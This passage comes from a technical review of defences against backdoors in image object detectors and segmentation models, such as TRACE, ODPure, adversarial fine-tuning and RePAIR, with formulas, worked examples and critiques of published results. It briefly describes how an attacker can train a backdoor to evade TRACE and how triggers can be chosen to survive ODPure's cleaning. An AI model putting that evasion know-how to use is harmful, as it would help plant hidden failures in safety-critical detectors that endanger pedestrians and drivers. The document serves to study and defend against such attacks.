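$$T=\sigma(V_F)-\sigma(V_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

and a high $T$ marks a suspicious image. Suppose a clean image has $V_F=0.02$ and $V_B=0.05$. Its score is $0.505-0.5125$, or about −0.008. If the image contains a trigger that creates a false person, $V_B$ might fall to 0.008, which is the variance Zhang and colleagues measured for one such trigger. The score then rises to 0.003. If a trigger hides an object instead, $V_B$ might stay at 0.05 while $V_F$ rises to 0.12, for a score of 0.017.

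With a threshold of zero, the rule flags an image whenever $V_F$ is larger than $V_B$. This is useful for a defender who has no examples to set a threshold with. Zhang and colleagues report that TRACE with a threshold of zero did better on average than Detector Cleanse with its best threshold.

### TRACE on seven attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on seven attacks. The table gives the AUC for YOLOv5 on COCO.

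| Attack | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Regional misclassification | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Global misclassification | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Disappearance, one victim class | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Disappearance, any class | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| All objects missing (Blinding) | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Disappearance when two ordinary objects appear together | 0.82 | 0.66 |

TRACE was less accurate on the other designs, with an average AUC on COCO of 0.85 for Faster R-CNN and 0.82 for DETR. It was weakest when the trigger was a pair of ordinary objects, with an AUC of 0.75 on Faster R-CNN and 0.76 on DETR. Such objects are part of the normal scene, so the detector's response to them is hard to tell from its usual behaviour.

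These results apply to strong backdoors, because Zhang and colleagues tested the defences only against attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. They reasoned that a failed attack is meaningless and would distort the comparison. But a backdoor that works half the time is still dangerous, and its effects may be less consistent and so harder for TRACE to detect.

### Does TRACE need two expensive searches?

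In their paper on adversarial fine-tuning, Dunnett and colleagues criticise TRACE for relying on "two independent and expensive search procedures", one for misclassification and one for disappearance. They conclude that running both on every image would take too much computation.

This description is inaccurate in two ways. TRACE runs the detector on a fixed number of altered copies, 30 for the background test and 50 for the foreground test, rather than searching by optimisation. The tests also don't divide the attacks as Dunnett and colleagues say, because a misclassification can affect both tests. TRACE combines the two results into one score, so the defender doesn't have to decide which attack to look for.

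The complaint about running time is more reasonable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE takes extra time but don't say how much. YOLOv5 normally took 5.1 milliseconds per image in the Sponge tests. At that speed, processing 80 copies would take about 0.4 seconds, so the defender could check roughly one frame in 12 from a camera that records 30 a second. Processing several copies at once might reduce the delay. TRACE needs the same number of copies however many objects are in the image, whereas Detector Cleanse needs 100 blends for every box.

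### Training a backdoor to evade TRACE

Zhang and colleagues also tested TRACE against an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. They added a penalty to the detector's training loss that grows the more the trigger changes an image's background and foreground variances. A larger weight on this penalty makes the backdoor harder for TRACE to find but less reliable. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then TRACE's AUC.

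| Weight on evading TRACE | Generation | Disappearance | Regional misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 98%, 0.94 | 89%, 0.85 | 95%, 0.93 |
| 0.0001 | 84%, 0.75 | 75%, 0.58 | 81%, 0.70 |
| 0.0005 | 73%, 0.62 | 58%, 0.59 | 68%, 0.61 |

They conclude that TRACE remains robust because evading it significantly weakens the attack. The middle row doesn't support this for disappearance attacks. An attacker who accepts a success rate of 75% can make TRACE almost no better than guessing, and many attackers would settle for hiding three objects out of four. This attacker has to control training, so the result matters most to someone who uses a detector from an untrusted supplier.

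### ODPure: 45 damaged and restored copies

Zeng, Duan and colleagues described ODPure in September 2026 and called it the first cleaning method designed for detectors. ODPure applies many different treatments and combines the results, rather than relying on one heavy treatment.

ODPure starts by making 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 types of damage at three strengths each. The types include random noise, several kinds of blur, artificial snow and fog, and JPEG compression. The variety matters because triggers are sensitive to some types of damage and barely affected by others. In one test on COCO, a disappearance attack on YOLOv5 succeeded 99.9% of the time on untreated images. A moderate out-of-focus blur cut this to 34.5%, while changing the contrast had almost no effect. Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy on real objects fell more evenly across the types of damage.

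ODPure then restores each copy with a diffusion model, which learns what natural images look like by learning to turn noisy images into clear ones. The restoration first removes noise and blur, then uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to add sharp edges and texture. The model was trained on a large collection of other images, so the defender doesn't need the detector's training data. After the moderate blur, restoration raised mAP from 0.428 to 0.515 and lowered attack success further, from 34.5% to 30.0%.

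Finally, ODPure runs the detector on all 45 restored copies and collects the boxes. It groups nearby boxes of the same class, discards groups that are too small, and keeps the box with the highest confidence score from each remaining group.

### Counting the votes

ODPure decides whether two boxes belong together by adding one minus their IoU to the distance between their centres, scaled to the size of the image. Boxes count as neighbours if the total is at most 0.5. Suppose two "car" boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, in a 640 by 640 image, are offset sideways by 20 pixels. Their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, and the scaled distance between their centres is 0.02. The total is 0.33 + 0.02, or 0.35, so they are neighbours. With an offset of 40 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.43 and the total rises to about 0.62, so they are no longer neighbours.

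A group needs at least one box with ten boxes in its neighbourhood, counting itself. In practice, the detector has to report the same object in about the same place in at least ten of the 45 copies. The table shows how this might work for a street scene.

| Object in the image | Reports from the 45 copies | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Car without a trigger | "Car" in 43 | Car |
| Trigger that creates a false person | "Person" in 6 | Nothing |
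| Car with a misclassification trigger | "Car" in 31, "person" in 8 | Car |
| Pedestrian with a disappearance trigger | "Person" in 12 | Person |

The pedestrian reappears although the trigger still worked in 33 copies. With three fewer votes, the pedestrian would stay missing. ODPure counts each class separately, so if the third row had 25 votes for "car" and 14 for "person", the final output would contain both labels. Raising the minimum above ten would remove more false objects but also miss more real objects that the trigger hides.

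### How well ODPure cleans an image

Zeng and colleagues tested ODPure on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN with PASCAL VOC and COCO, using a chessboard patch as the trigger. On COCO, misclassification attacks on YOLOv5 succeeded 94.6% of the time without ODPure and 1.5% of the time with it. On Faster R-CNN, they still succeeded 16.3% of the time with ODPure. Generation attacks, which had succeeded between 65% and almost 100% of the time, never succeeded after ODPure cleaned the images.

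Disappearance attacks survived cleaning more often, with success rates of 18.9% to 28.0% across the four combinations of detector and dataset. Overall accuracy does not reflect these failures. On COCO, YOLOv5's mAP after cleaning was 0.541, slightly above its normal 0.540, yet the detector still missed a quarter of the targeted people.

The remaining failures seem to come from particular objects on which the trigger is hard to disrupt. When Zeng and colleagues picked one of the 45 restored copies at random instead of voting, the disappearance attack on COCO succeeded 38% of the time. If each copy independently gave every object a 62% chance of detection, almost all objects would get at least ten votes. But 25% did not, so the trigger must have kept working on some objects in nearly every copy.

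Accuracy sometimes rose after cleaning, and the vote probably explains more of this gain than the diffusion model does. Combining 45 sets of detections corrects errors that any one copy would contain, whereas the random copy in the same experiment had an mAP of only 0.459, below the 0.524 of the untreated images. Zeng and colleagues, however, attribute the gain mainly to the diffusion model, which may repair flaws in the original photographs.

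The defence still needs restoration. When the detector ran on the 45 damaged copies without restoring them, the disappearance attack succeeded 94.5% of the time on COCO. A likely reason is that the treatments that disable the trigger also make people hard to recognise, so few hidden people reach ten votes.

### Why ZIP loses so much accuracy

ZIP, a cleaning method for image classifiers, also uses a diffusion model. It removes the colour and blurs the image to destroy the trigger, then restores the image. It uses a fixed strength for each treatment and doesn't combine the detections by vote.

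Zeng and colleagues adapted ZIP to detection and compared it with ODPure on one case, the misclassification attack on YOLOv5 with COCO. ZIP reduced attack success to 2.8%, close to ODPure's 1.5%, but its mAP was only 0.306, compared with 0.520 for ODPure. They describe ZIP's mAP as a fall from 0.528, the detector's mAP on clean images. The mAP on triggered images was 0.004 before cleaning, so ZIP did recover many detections, but a defender who cleans every image needs accuracy closer to the normal level than ZIP provides.

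ZIP is also unreliable on the classifiers it was designed for. *Lite-BD* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, ZIP cut attack success to about 6% when the trigger was a second image blended over the whole picture, but left it at 100% when the trigger was a simple patch. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes such failures to ZIP treating the whole image the same way whatever the trigger. ODPure mixes treatments, which should make it less dependent on the form of the trigger, but its own results show that the problem remains.

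### Plain white patches and pictures of objects

Zeng and colleagues tried two triggers that they expected to be harder to remove. One was a picture of a Poké Ball, a red and white toy ball, which the diffusion model might mistake for a real object and restore. The other was a plain white square, which has no fine texture for blur or noise to destroy. The table shows the range of attack success after cleaning across the same four detector and dataset combinations.

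| Trigger | Misclassification | Disappearance | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 1.5–17.4% | 18.9–28.0% | 0% |
| Poké Ball | 19.8–46.0% | 17.8–35.1% | 6.7–29.2% |
| White square | 52.9–72.6% | 24.4–56.4% | 37.0–57.0% |

The generation column is the fairest comparison because all three triggers there were 15 by 15 pixels, while the chessboard in the other two columns was 29 by 29. Replacing the chessboard with a white square of the same size raised the success rate of generation attacks from zero to between 37% and 57%.

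ODPure still reduces the success of attacks with the white square, but by less than Zeng and colleagues state. They put the reduction at over 60%, but in their detailed results the largest was from 86.6% to 38.5%, a relative drop of 56%, and the smallest was from 91.1% to 70.9%, a drop of 22%.

Zeng and colleagues present the white square as an adaptive attack, but an attacker could easily choose it without knowing about ODPure. Luo and colleagues' disappearance attack already used a white patch. A more determined attacker could add damaged and restored copies of the trigger to the training data, so that the detector learns to respond to those as well. Zeng and colleagues did not test this attack.

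### Running time

ODPure takes about 15 seconds to clean an image on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Restoring the 45 copies takes nearly all of that time, while damaging the images and counting the votes takes less than 0.05 seconds. A camera that records 30 frames a second would produce about 450 frames in the time ODPure takes to clean one.

Zeng and colleagues suggest using ODPure where a delay is acceptable, such as in safety audits of recorded images. They hope faster diffusion models will cut the number of restoration steps tenfold. Even if the running time also fell tenfold, each image would still take 1.5 seconds, which is too slow for a car to react to a pedestrian.

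A defender could use TRACE to select suspicious images and ODPure to clean only those. This would save much time and leave most harmless images unaltered, but any triggered image that TRACE missed would go uncleaned. No published test covers this combination. For now, a system that has to respond within a fraction of a second can at most run TRACE on a sample of frames. It also needs a safe response when TRACE flags a frame, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor.

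## Repairing a backdoored detector with a little clean data

A repair changes the detector's weights once to try to remove the backdoor, and the detector then runs at its normal speed. Checking or cleaning each image at run time leaves the backdoor in place and slows down every prediction. To repair a detector, the defender needs access to its weights and some clean, labelled images. The studies below usually use between 25 and 1,000 clean images, too few to train a good detector from scratch.

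### Ordinary fine-tuning and pruning

Luo and colleagues tried to remove their own disappearance backdoor from Faster R-CNN. They fine-tuned the detector on 10% of the clean test images, using the original learning rate. Its mAP on triggered images was 0.106 before fine-tuning and still below 0.15 afterwards, compared with 0.352 for a detector without the backdoor. When they pruned the least active neurons instead, mAP on triggered images fell further as they removed more neurons.

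Low mAP on triggered images shows that the detector still fails, but not how many objects it misses, because duplicate and badly placed boxes also lower mAP. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues counted the missing objects after fine-tuning traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, repeating the test ten times at each size with different images. Their disappearance attack hid 84% to 98% of the triggered signs before fine-tuning and, in most cases, still hid more than 40% afterwards.

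They also tested FT-SAM (sharpness-aware fine-tuning). At each step, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the correction there, and applies it to the original weights. This may move the detector further from its backdoored state than ordinary fine-tuning. FT-SAM weakened Chan and colleagues' misclassification attack on FCOS. In every other combination of detector and repair, that attack and the *BadDet+* misclassification attack remained serious threats.

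Heavier pruning doesn't solve the problem. In their later paper on adversarial fine-tuning, Dunnett and colleagues raised the pruning level from 10% to 90%. Misclassification attacks succeeded less than half the time only when pruning exceeded 50% for YOLOv5, 60% for DINO and 70% for FCOS. At those levels the detectors had lost much of their ordinary accuracy and still did not recover the true classes of triggered objects. Disappearance attacks succeeded more often as pruning increased, which is expected because a damaged detector misses more objects of every kind.

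### Resetting one part of a two-stage detector

Zhang used module inconsistency analysis, the comparison of a two-stage detector's proposal network with its classification head, to guide a repair. The defender

1. identifies which of the two parts contains most of the backdoor;
2. replaces that part's weights with random values;
3. fine-tunes the whole detector on clean images, with random flips and changes of colour and brightness.

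The reset erases even the weights that fine-tuning alone would barely change, and fine-tuning then rebuilds the part from clean examples.

Zhang tested the repair on four two-stage detectors with a backdoor that makes objects disappear when a white patch is present. On Faster R-CNN, mAP on triggered images rose from 0.088 to 0.285, compared with 0.149 after plain fine-tuning. The other three detectors improved by similar amounts. The flips and colour changes account for only a small part of the advantage, because one detector reached 0.262 without them and 0.291 with them.

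The abstract reports that clean accuracy fell by less than 4%, but the detailed results show a larger drop. Clean mAP fell by between 0.052 and 0.076, or 15% to 21% of its original value. Plain fine-tuning lowered it by nearly as much, so the reset itself caused little of the loss.

A more serious reason for doubt is that each of the four repaired detectors scores the same on clean and triggered images, to three decimal places on all six accuracy measures. A patch on every object should slightly reduce any detector's accuracy, as Luo and colleagues' patch of the same relative size did with a clean Faster R-CNN. Zhang takes the identical scores as a sign that the backdoor has gone, but they look more like a reporting error. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on this repair.

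Clean images alone are also not enough, because measuring the inconsistency requires triggered images. Even if the defender makes some with a candidate trigger, the measurement doesn't show which part to reset, because it is the difference between the two parts' scores, which is the same for both. In practice, the defender can reset each part in turn and test both repaired detectors on the triggered images.

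### Altering one object to imitate the trigger

A defender without triggered images can create substitutes. Adversarial fine-tuning, a repair first developed for image classifiers, searches for small pixel changes that make the model fail and then trains the model to predict correctly despite them. In a backdoored model, these changes tend to exploit the same shortcut as the trigger, so training against them weakens the backdoor.

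Dunnett and colleagues adapted this method to detectors in May 2026. For each clean image, the defender

1. chooses one object that the detector already finds correctly, favouring those with high confidence scores;
2. searches for pixel changes inside that object's box that would make the detector mislabel or miss it;
3. trains the detector on both the clean image and the altered one, with an extra loss for the chosen object.

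The search takes 30 steps and can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On FCOS and YOLOv5, smaller limits did little to weaken the backdoor, and a limit of 32 worked less well than 8. Dunnett and colleagues explain that larger changes let the search fool the detector in many ways unrelated to the backdoor.

### A gate between mislabelling and hiding

The defender doesn't know whether the backdoor mislabels objects or hides them, so the search works towards both. Let $\tau$ be the detector's score threshold. For a candidate box matched to the chosen object, let $s^{\text{true}}$ be the score of the true class, $s^{\text{other}}$ the highest score of any other class, and $s^{\max}$ the highest score overall. The two search losses are

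$$L_{\text{mis}}=\operatorname{softplus}(\tau-s^{\text{other}}),\qquad L_{\text{dis}}=\operatorname{softplus}(s^{\max}-\tau)$$

where $\operatorname{softplus}(t)=\ln(1+e^{t})$ is a smooth function that rises with $t$. $L_{\text{mis}}$ is small when a wrong class has a high score, and $L_{\text{dis}}$ is small when every class has a low score. A soft gate gives more weight to whichever loss is smaller:

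$$g_{\text{mis}}=\frac{e^{-L_{\text{mis}}}}{e^{-L_{\text{mis}}}+e^{-L_{\text{dis}}}},\qquad g_{\text{dis}}=1-g_{\text{mis}}$$

The search then minimises

$$L_{\text{search}}=g_{\text{mis}}\,(L_{\text{mis}}+L_{\text{con}})+g_{\text{dis}}\,L_{\text{dis}}$$

averaged over the matched boxes. $L_{\text{con}}$ is the entropy of the wrong classes' scores after rescaling them to sum to one. It encourages the search to raise one wrong class rather than several, as a misclassification backdoor would.

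Suppose the object is a stop sign, the threshold is 0.5 and the detector has three classes. The table shows one box at each stage of the search.

| | Early in the search | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "stop" | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Score for "speed limit" | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Score for "give way" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $L_{\text{mis}}$ | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| $L_{\text{dis}}$ | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| $L_{\text{con}}$ | 0.50 | 0.24 |
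| Weight on mislabelling, $g_{\text{mis}}$ | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Weight on hiding, $g_{\text{dis}}$ | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| $L_{\text{search}}$ | 1.02 | 0.82 |

At first the true score is just above the threshold, so hiding the sign looks slightly easier. Once "speed limit" has a high score, the gate favours mislabelling.

The gate gives only slightly more weight to one objective than the other, so both always have a considerable influence on the search. Dunnett and colleagues say that the gate becomes nearly deterministic when one objective is clearly easier, but their formula doesn't allow this. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so $L_{\text{mis}}$ can exceed $L_{\text{dis}}$ by at most $\tau$, and $L_{\text{dis}}$ can exceed $L_{\text{mis}}$ by at most $1-\tau$. With a threshold of 0.5, neither weight can exceed 0.62.

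### Training the predictions for that object

The repair step uses two more losses on the same matched boxes:

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\operatorname{softplus}(\tau-s^{\text{true}}),\qquad L_{\text{sup}}=\operatorname{softplus}(s^{\text{other}}-\tau)$$

The recovery loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ pushes the true class above the threshold, and the suppression loss $L_{\text{sup}}$ pushes the others below it. With $x$ as the clean image, $x'$ as the altered one, $L_{\text{det}}$ as the detector's ordinary loss and $J$ as the set of matched boxes, the full loss is

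$$L=L_{\text{det}}(x)+L_{\text{det}}(x')+\frac{\lambda}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}\big(L_{\text{rec}}(j)+L_{\text{sup}}(j)\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 for FCOS and DINO and 0.01 for YOLOv5. For the altered stop sign in the table, each added loss is 0.80. If training raises the "stop" score to 0.90 and lowers the "speed limit" score to 0.10, both losses fall to 0.51. Training with the recovery loss alone could leave "stop" at 0.90 and "speed limit" at 0.70, and the detector would then report both signs.

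DINO's own procedure for matching boxes to the object uses class scores, so the matched box could change whenever the search changed the scores. Dunnett and colleagues instead used every box whose IoU with the object was above 0.5, which made the repair more effective.

### How far other boxes can divert the search

An ordinary detection loss covers the whole image, so most of its gradient may come from boxes unrelated to the chosen object. Dunnett and colleagues derive a bound on how far this could divert the search for pixel changes.

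Let $a$ be the gradient from the matched boxes and $b$ the gradient from all the others. A search that used every box would follow $a+b$ instead of $a$. The cosine of the angle between these directions is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are at right angles. The derivation assumes that neither $a$ nor $a+b$ is zero, and that for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and some $\beta\ge 0$

$$|a\cdot b|\le\rho\,\|a\|^2,\qquad \|b\|\le\beta\,\|a\|$$

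The first condition limits how much the other boxes help or oppose the target, and the second limits the size of their gradient. From the first,

$$a\cdot(a+b)=\|a\|^2+a\cdot b\ \ge\ (1-\rho)\,\|a\|^2$$

and from the second,

$$\|a+b\|\le\|a\|+\|b\|\le(1+\beta)\,\|a\|$$

Dividing the first result by $\|a\|\,\|a+b\|$ and using the second gives

$$\cos(a,\,a+b)\ \ge\ \frac{1-\rho}{1+\beta}$$

Suppose $\rho=0.2$ and $\beta=4$, meaning the other boxes' gradient is up to four times as long as the target's. The cosine is then at least $0.8/5=0.16$, which allows an angle of up to 81 degrees. A search that uses only the matched boxes follows $a$ exactly, so its cosine is 1.

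This is a worst-case limit, and real detectors may not come close to it. Dunnett and colleagues give no measured values of $\rho$ or $\beta$. Their derivation also concerns the gradient with respect to the pixels, whereas the repair updates the weights using their own gradient. The same algebra would apply to the weights only if similar conditions held there. Dilution is therefore a plausible reason why ordinary fine-tuning fails, but the bound does not establish it.

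### Attack success and accuracy after the repair

Dunnett and colleagues tested the repair on FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO against the two *BadDet+* attacks, misclassification and disappearance, and Chan and colleagues' misclassification attack. The defender had about 5% of the clean training data (500 images for PASCAL VOC and 100 for traffic signs). The researchers repeated each test with five random selections of this data. The simpler search in the table has no gate and instead looks for whatever raises the object's classification loss most. Each cell gives the medians for attack success, true detection rate and the share of the original clean mAP that the detector kept.

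| Repair | PASCAL VOC | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.5%, 9.8%, 98.1% | 72.2%, 35.9%, 105.3% |
| Pruning | 96.7%, 3.1%, 72.1% | 87.0%, 13.2%, 101.8% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 94.7%, 9.2%, 97.2% | 74.7%, 34.8%, 106.6% |
| FT-SAM | 94.8%, 15.6%, 99.5% | 65.3%, 42.7%, 93.1% |
| Gated search, no added loss | 49.0%, 71.1%, 96.9% | 18.3%, 89.2%, 98.0% |
| Gated search with added loss | 16.3%, 67.6%, 90.0% | 3.7%, 86.1%, 90.5% |
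| Simpler search with added loss | 25.4%, 56.5%, 95.3% | 5.9%, 91.2%, 95.0% |

The full method is far better than any of the four older repairs, but it lowers the detector's ordinary accuracy by about a tenth, so an mAP of 0.50 would fall to about 0.45. On PASCAL VOC, about a third of the triggered objects in misclassification attacks still lacked a correct detection after the repair.

The repair was weaker with smaller clean sets, though it still worked much better than the older methods. With 1.25% of the training data, or roughly 125 images, median attack success on PASCAL VOC rose to 26.9% and the true detection rate fell to 54.3%. With roughly 25 traffic-sign images, median attack success was 10.8% and the true detection rate was 86.9%. Attack success was higher, at 15.1%, with twice as many traffic-sign images, so the result of any one repair on so little data depends partly on chance.

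The method also worked on COCO, where the defender had 1,000 clean images and median attack success stayed below 33%. On photographs of real traffic signs with physical triggers, the median true detection rate was similar to that on the digital test images, but there were more bad cases.

The repair takes a modest amount of computing time. At the speeds Dunnett and colleagues measured on an H100 graphics card, 30 passes through 500 images would take 1 to 2.5 hours, depending on the detector. The search for pixel changes accounts for most of that time.

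A defender may get worse results than these. Dunnett and colleagues chose which parts of each detector to retrain, the limit on pixel changes and $\lambda$ by comparing attack success at different settings. A defender without the trigger can't make that comparison and would have to trust that the published settings suit a new detector.

### Disappearance and generation attacks

Two of the three attacks tested were misclassification attacks, so the overall medians mostly reflect those. The next table gives the median attack success for each attack type.

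| Repair | VOC, misclassification | VOC, disappearance | Signs, misclassification | Signs, disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated search, no added loss | 64.9% | 36.4% | 23.9% | 13.8% |
| Gated search with added loss | 12.6% | 37.9% | 1.4% | 25.1% |
| Simpler search with added loss | 17.4% | 38.5% | 0.9% | 11.2% |

The added recovery loss greatly reduced misclassification, but it did not reduce disappearance on PASCAL VOC and made it worse on traffic signs. This is surprising because the loss directly raises the true class's score. If dilution were the main obstacle, concentrating the repair on the hidden object should have reduced disappearance too.

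One likely cause is the loss of ordinary accuracy. A detector that misses more objects in general also misses more triggered ones, and the tester counts each of those misses as a successful attack. Dunnett and colleagues saw this on FCOS, where mAP fell and the success rate of the disappearance attack rose as they increased $\lambda$.

They recommend the gated search with the added loss for a defender who doesn't know the type of attack. Their results support this for PASCAL VOC but not for traffic signs, where the simpler search did better against both types of attack, kept more of the detector's accuracy and restored more of the true classes. On PASCAL VOC, no version of the method reduced disappearance below 36.4%, so a pedestrian detector repaired this way could still miss more than a third of the people who carry the trigger.

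The method doesn't cover generation attacks, which create a detection where there is no object, because its search alters a real, labelled object. Dunnett and colleagues leave these attacks to future work. Ordinary fine-tuning barely weakened the generation backdoors that Chan and colleagues tested. A defender who finds such a backdoor should replace the detector, or clean its input with ODPure if a delay of several seconds per image is acceptable.

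### Training a clean detector on poisoned data

A defender who holds the training data would ideally prevent the backdoor instead of repairing it. Li and colleagues' Anti-Backdoor Learning does this for image classifiers, and a survey by Abbasi and colleagues describes a later version that also makes the classifier robust to adversarial examples. A literature search found no equivalent for detectors. *ODPure*, published in September 2026, reviews detector defences but covers only methods that inspect finished models or check their output.

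Adapting Anti-Backdoor Learning to object detection would be difficult because, as in segmentation, the correct labels in a poisoned image make the low loss of the altered label hard to detect. Measuring the loss of each labelled object would help against misclassification attacks, but not against disappearance attacks, which delete the label needed for that measurement.

The closest alternative is to remove suspicious images before training. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs reconstructs an unfamiliar patch badly, so the method scores each image by the highest average reconstruction error in any 25 by 25 pixel square. It needs no access to the detector, and its autoencoder worked on images of military vehicles after training only on COCO.

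Liezenga and colleagues tested it on images with a colourful patch at a random position. The AUC was 0.97 on both COCO and PASCAL VOC and 0.94 on the military vehicles. The patch was 25 by 25 pixels, the same size as the squares, which may have helped. They suggest a cut-off at or above the 95th percentile of the errors in clean squares. Setting it at the 95th percentile could cause many false alarms, because an image of 320 by 320 pixels contains 87,616 overlapping squares and one square above the cut-off is enough to flag the image.

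They measured how well the method separates clean images from poisoned ones, but didn't train a detector on the images that remained. Poisoned images that escape the filter could still plant a backdoor, depending on the attack. In their tests on military vehicles, a misclassification attack on YOLOv10 succeeded at most 10% of the time with 20% of the images poisoned, while Luo and colleagues' disappearance attack needed to poison only 5% of the training data. The filter would also miss the umbrella backdoor, which changes only the labels, and might miss a trigger that is an ordinary object, such as a basketball, because an autoencoder can reconstruct it as well as anything else in the scene.

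## Defending a semantic segmentation model

Defences borrowed from image classifiers have not worked reliably on segmentation models, but two others take more account of how segmentation works. Segment Cleanse (2023) searches for a trigger and retrains the model. RePAIR (October 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and corrects individual pixels while the model runs. RePAIR has by far the best published results, but the tests did not include an attacker who knew how it works.

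### Fine-tuning and pruning

Lan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the Cityscapes training images so that their DeepLabV3 models labelled cars as road when a cartoon picture was in view. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on clean data. The table gives the share of car pixels still labelled as road after ten passes.

| Poisoned training images | No defence | 1% of clean data | 5% | 10% |
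|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at random positions | 93% | 91% | 42% | 8% |
| Trigger always close to a car | 95% | 95% | 59% | 55% |
| Random positions, plus random label changes | 97% | 96% | 47% | 29% |

Fine-tuning on ten per cent of the data, about 300 labelled street scenes, removed most of the simplest backdoor, but the backdoor trained with the trigger close to the cars kept more than half its strength. An attack's reach doesn't predict how well it survives fine-tuning. The version with random label changes worked best at long range, yet fine-tuning weakened it more than the short-range version.

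Pruning reduced segmentation quality more than it weakened the backdoors. When Lan and colleagues removed 30 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, attack success fell by only 2 to 9 percentage points, while clean mIoU fell from about 0.73 to 0.58–0.61.

Later attacks resist fine-tuning better. In the BADSEG study, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt-T models on 10% of the clean BDD100K data. The attack success rate fell from 83% to 39% for the cartoon and from 79% to 31% for a chequered patch placed on the object. The six BADSEG attacks still succeeded on about half of the victim pixels. The motorcycle backdoor of Abbasi and colleagues kept a success rate above 80% after fine-tuning on 20% of the clean data.

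The model's design matters too. Brosch and Maag fine-tuned SegFormer, a transformer, on 10% of the clean data after eight attacks. The attack success rate never fell by more than five percentage points, and for four of the attacks it rose slightly.

### Looking for triggered images

When Abbasi and colleagues set STRIP to reject 2% of clean images, it accepted at least 98% of the images containing their motorcycle on each of three datasets.

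It is less clear whether STRIP can detect the cartoon trigger. Abbasi and colleagues found that its entropy scores separated cartoon images from clean ones, while Zhang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The two groups adapted STRIP separately and tested it on different models, so a good result from one version is weak evidence that another will work.

To adapt TeCo, Zhang and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to each image, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, and used mIoU to measure how much the label map changed. They flagged images whose scores were more than one standard deviation above the mean. This caught between 12% and 38% of triggered images across nine attacks, while a threshold of three standard deviations caught none.

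They also report a separate AUC for each cut-off, with values between 0.48 and 0.61 at the most sensitive one. An AUC computed from the underlying scores wouldn't depend on a cut-off, so these were probably computed from the yes-or-no decisions. A better cut-off probably wouldn't make the method work, though, because their plots show the scores of clean and triggered images overlapping heavily.

Frequency analysis detects artificial triggers. A pasted picture tends to strengthen some of the wave patterns that make up an image, and Abbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on these patterns to tell poisoned images from clean ones. Its average AUC was 0.97 for the cartoon but only 0.55 for the motorcycle, and it flagged none of the images poisoned with the motorcycle. A defender who has the training data could use this check to find crude patches, but not natural objects.

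Abbasi and colleagues also showed training samples to three AI assistants and asked whether they looked backdoored. ChatGPT flagged 80% of the cartoon samples, Copilot 60% and Gemini 100%. None flagged any motorcycle samples. They reported no false-alarm rate for clean images. The test dates from 2025, so newer models may be better at noticing a pasted motorcycle.

Anti-Backdoor Learning did poorly against older attacks as well as the BADSEG ones. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, it cut the attack success rate from 83% to 72% for the cartoon trigger and from 79% to 55% for the chequered patch. For a black line across the image, the rate fell only from 18% to 16%, which makes it a weak example for their claim that the defence can mitigate simpler attacks.

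### Segment Cleanse

Mao and colleagues proposed Segment Cleanse in *Object-free backdoor attack and defense on semantic segmentation* (2023). The method adapts Neural Cleanse to reconstruct candidate triggers for objects instead of whole images, then retrains the model to remove any backdoor it finds.

Brosch and Maag used it as a comparison for RePAIR. The defender in their test had 1,000 clean images, equal to a third of the Cityscapes training set. The defender did not know the target class, so the search covered every possible class, with up to 100 passes through the images for each. The repair then retrained only the decoder, which turns features into a label map, for 20 passes.

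This is a lot of clean data for a repair. Like Neural Cleanse, the method fails if its search can't reconstruct something resembling the trigger, because the defender then has nothing to train the model against.

### Car features under a road label

RePAIR defends a segmentation model without reconstructing the trigger. A segmentation model first turns the image into features, which are lists of numbers describing each region. The last part of the model, the head, turns these features into class probabilities. Brosch and Maag started from the observation that a backdoor changes the head's decision more than it changes the features. When a trigger makes the model label a car as road, for example, the features often still look like those of a car.

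They describe the change in the decision as a transfer of probability from the victim class $v$ to the target class $t$. Let $p$ be a pixel's class probabilities without the trigger and $q$ its probabilities with the trigger. Then

$$q=p+\xi\,(e_t-e_v),\qquad 0\le\xi\le p_v$$

where $\xi$ is the amount of probability that moves, and $e_c$ is a list with a 1 for class $c$ and a 0 for every other class.

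Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.8 for "car", 0.1 for "road" and 0.1 for everything else. Moving 0.5 from "car" to "road" leaves "car" at 0.3 and "road" at 0.6, so the label changes to "road". Because the lead of "car" over "road" falls by twice the amount moved, any transfer above 0.35, half the original lead of 0.7, would have changed the label.

Moving 0.5 back would undo the attack exactly, but the defender knows neither $\xi$ nor $p$. A real backdoor may also disturb other classes, and Brosch and Maag present the equation only as a local approximation. RePAIR has to estimate the direction of the transfer by finding the two classes involved, and its size by looking at similar pixels in other images. The defender

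1. collects a pool of unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger;
2. compares the features with the output for every ordered pair of classes, and looks for a pair with unusually many contradictions;
3. screens the pool and keeps a reference set of images in which the victim class looks normal;
4. marks the suspicious pixels in each new image;
5. corrects the marked pixels.

The defender needs access to the model's internal features, but no labels, no retraining and no prior knowledge of the attack.

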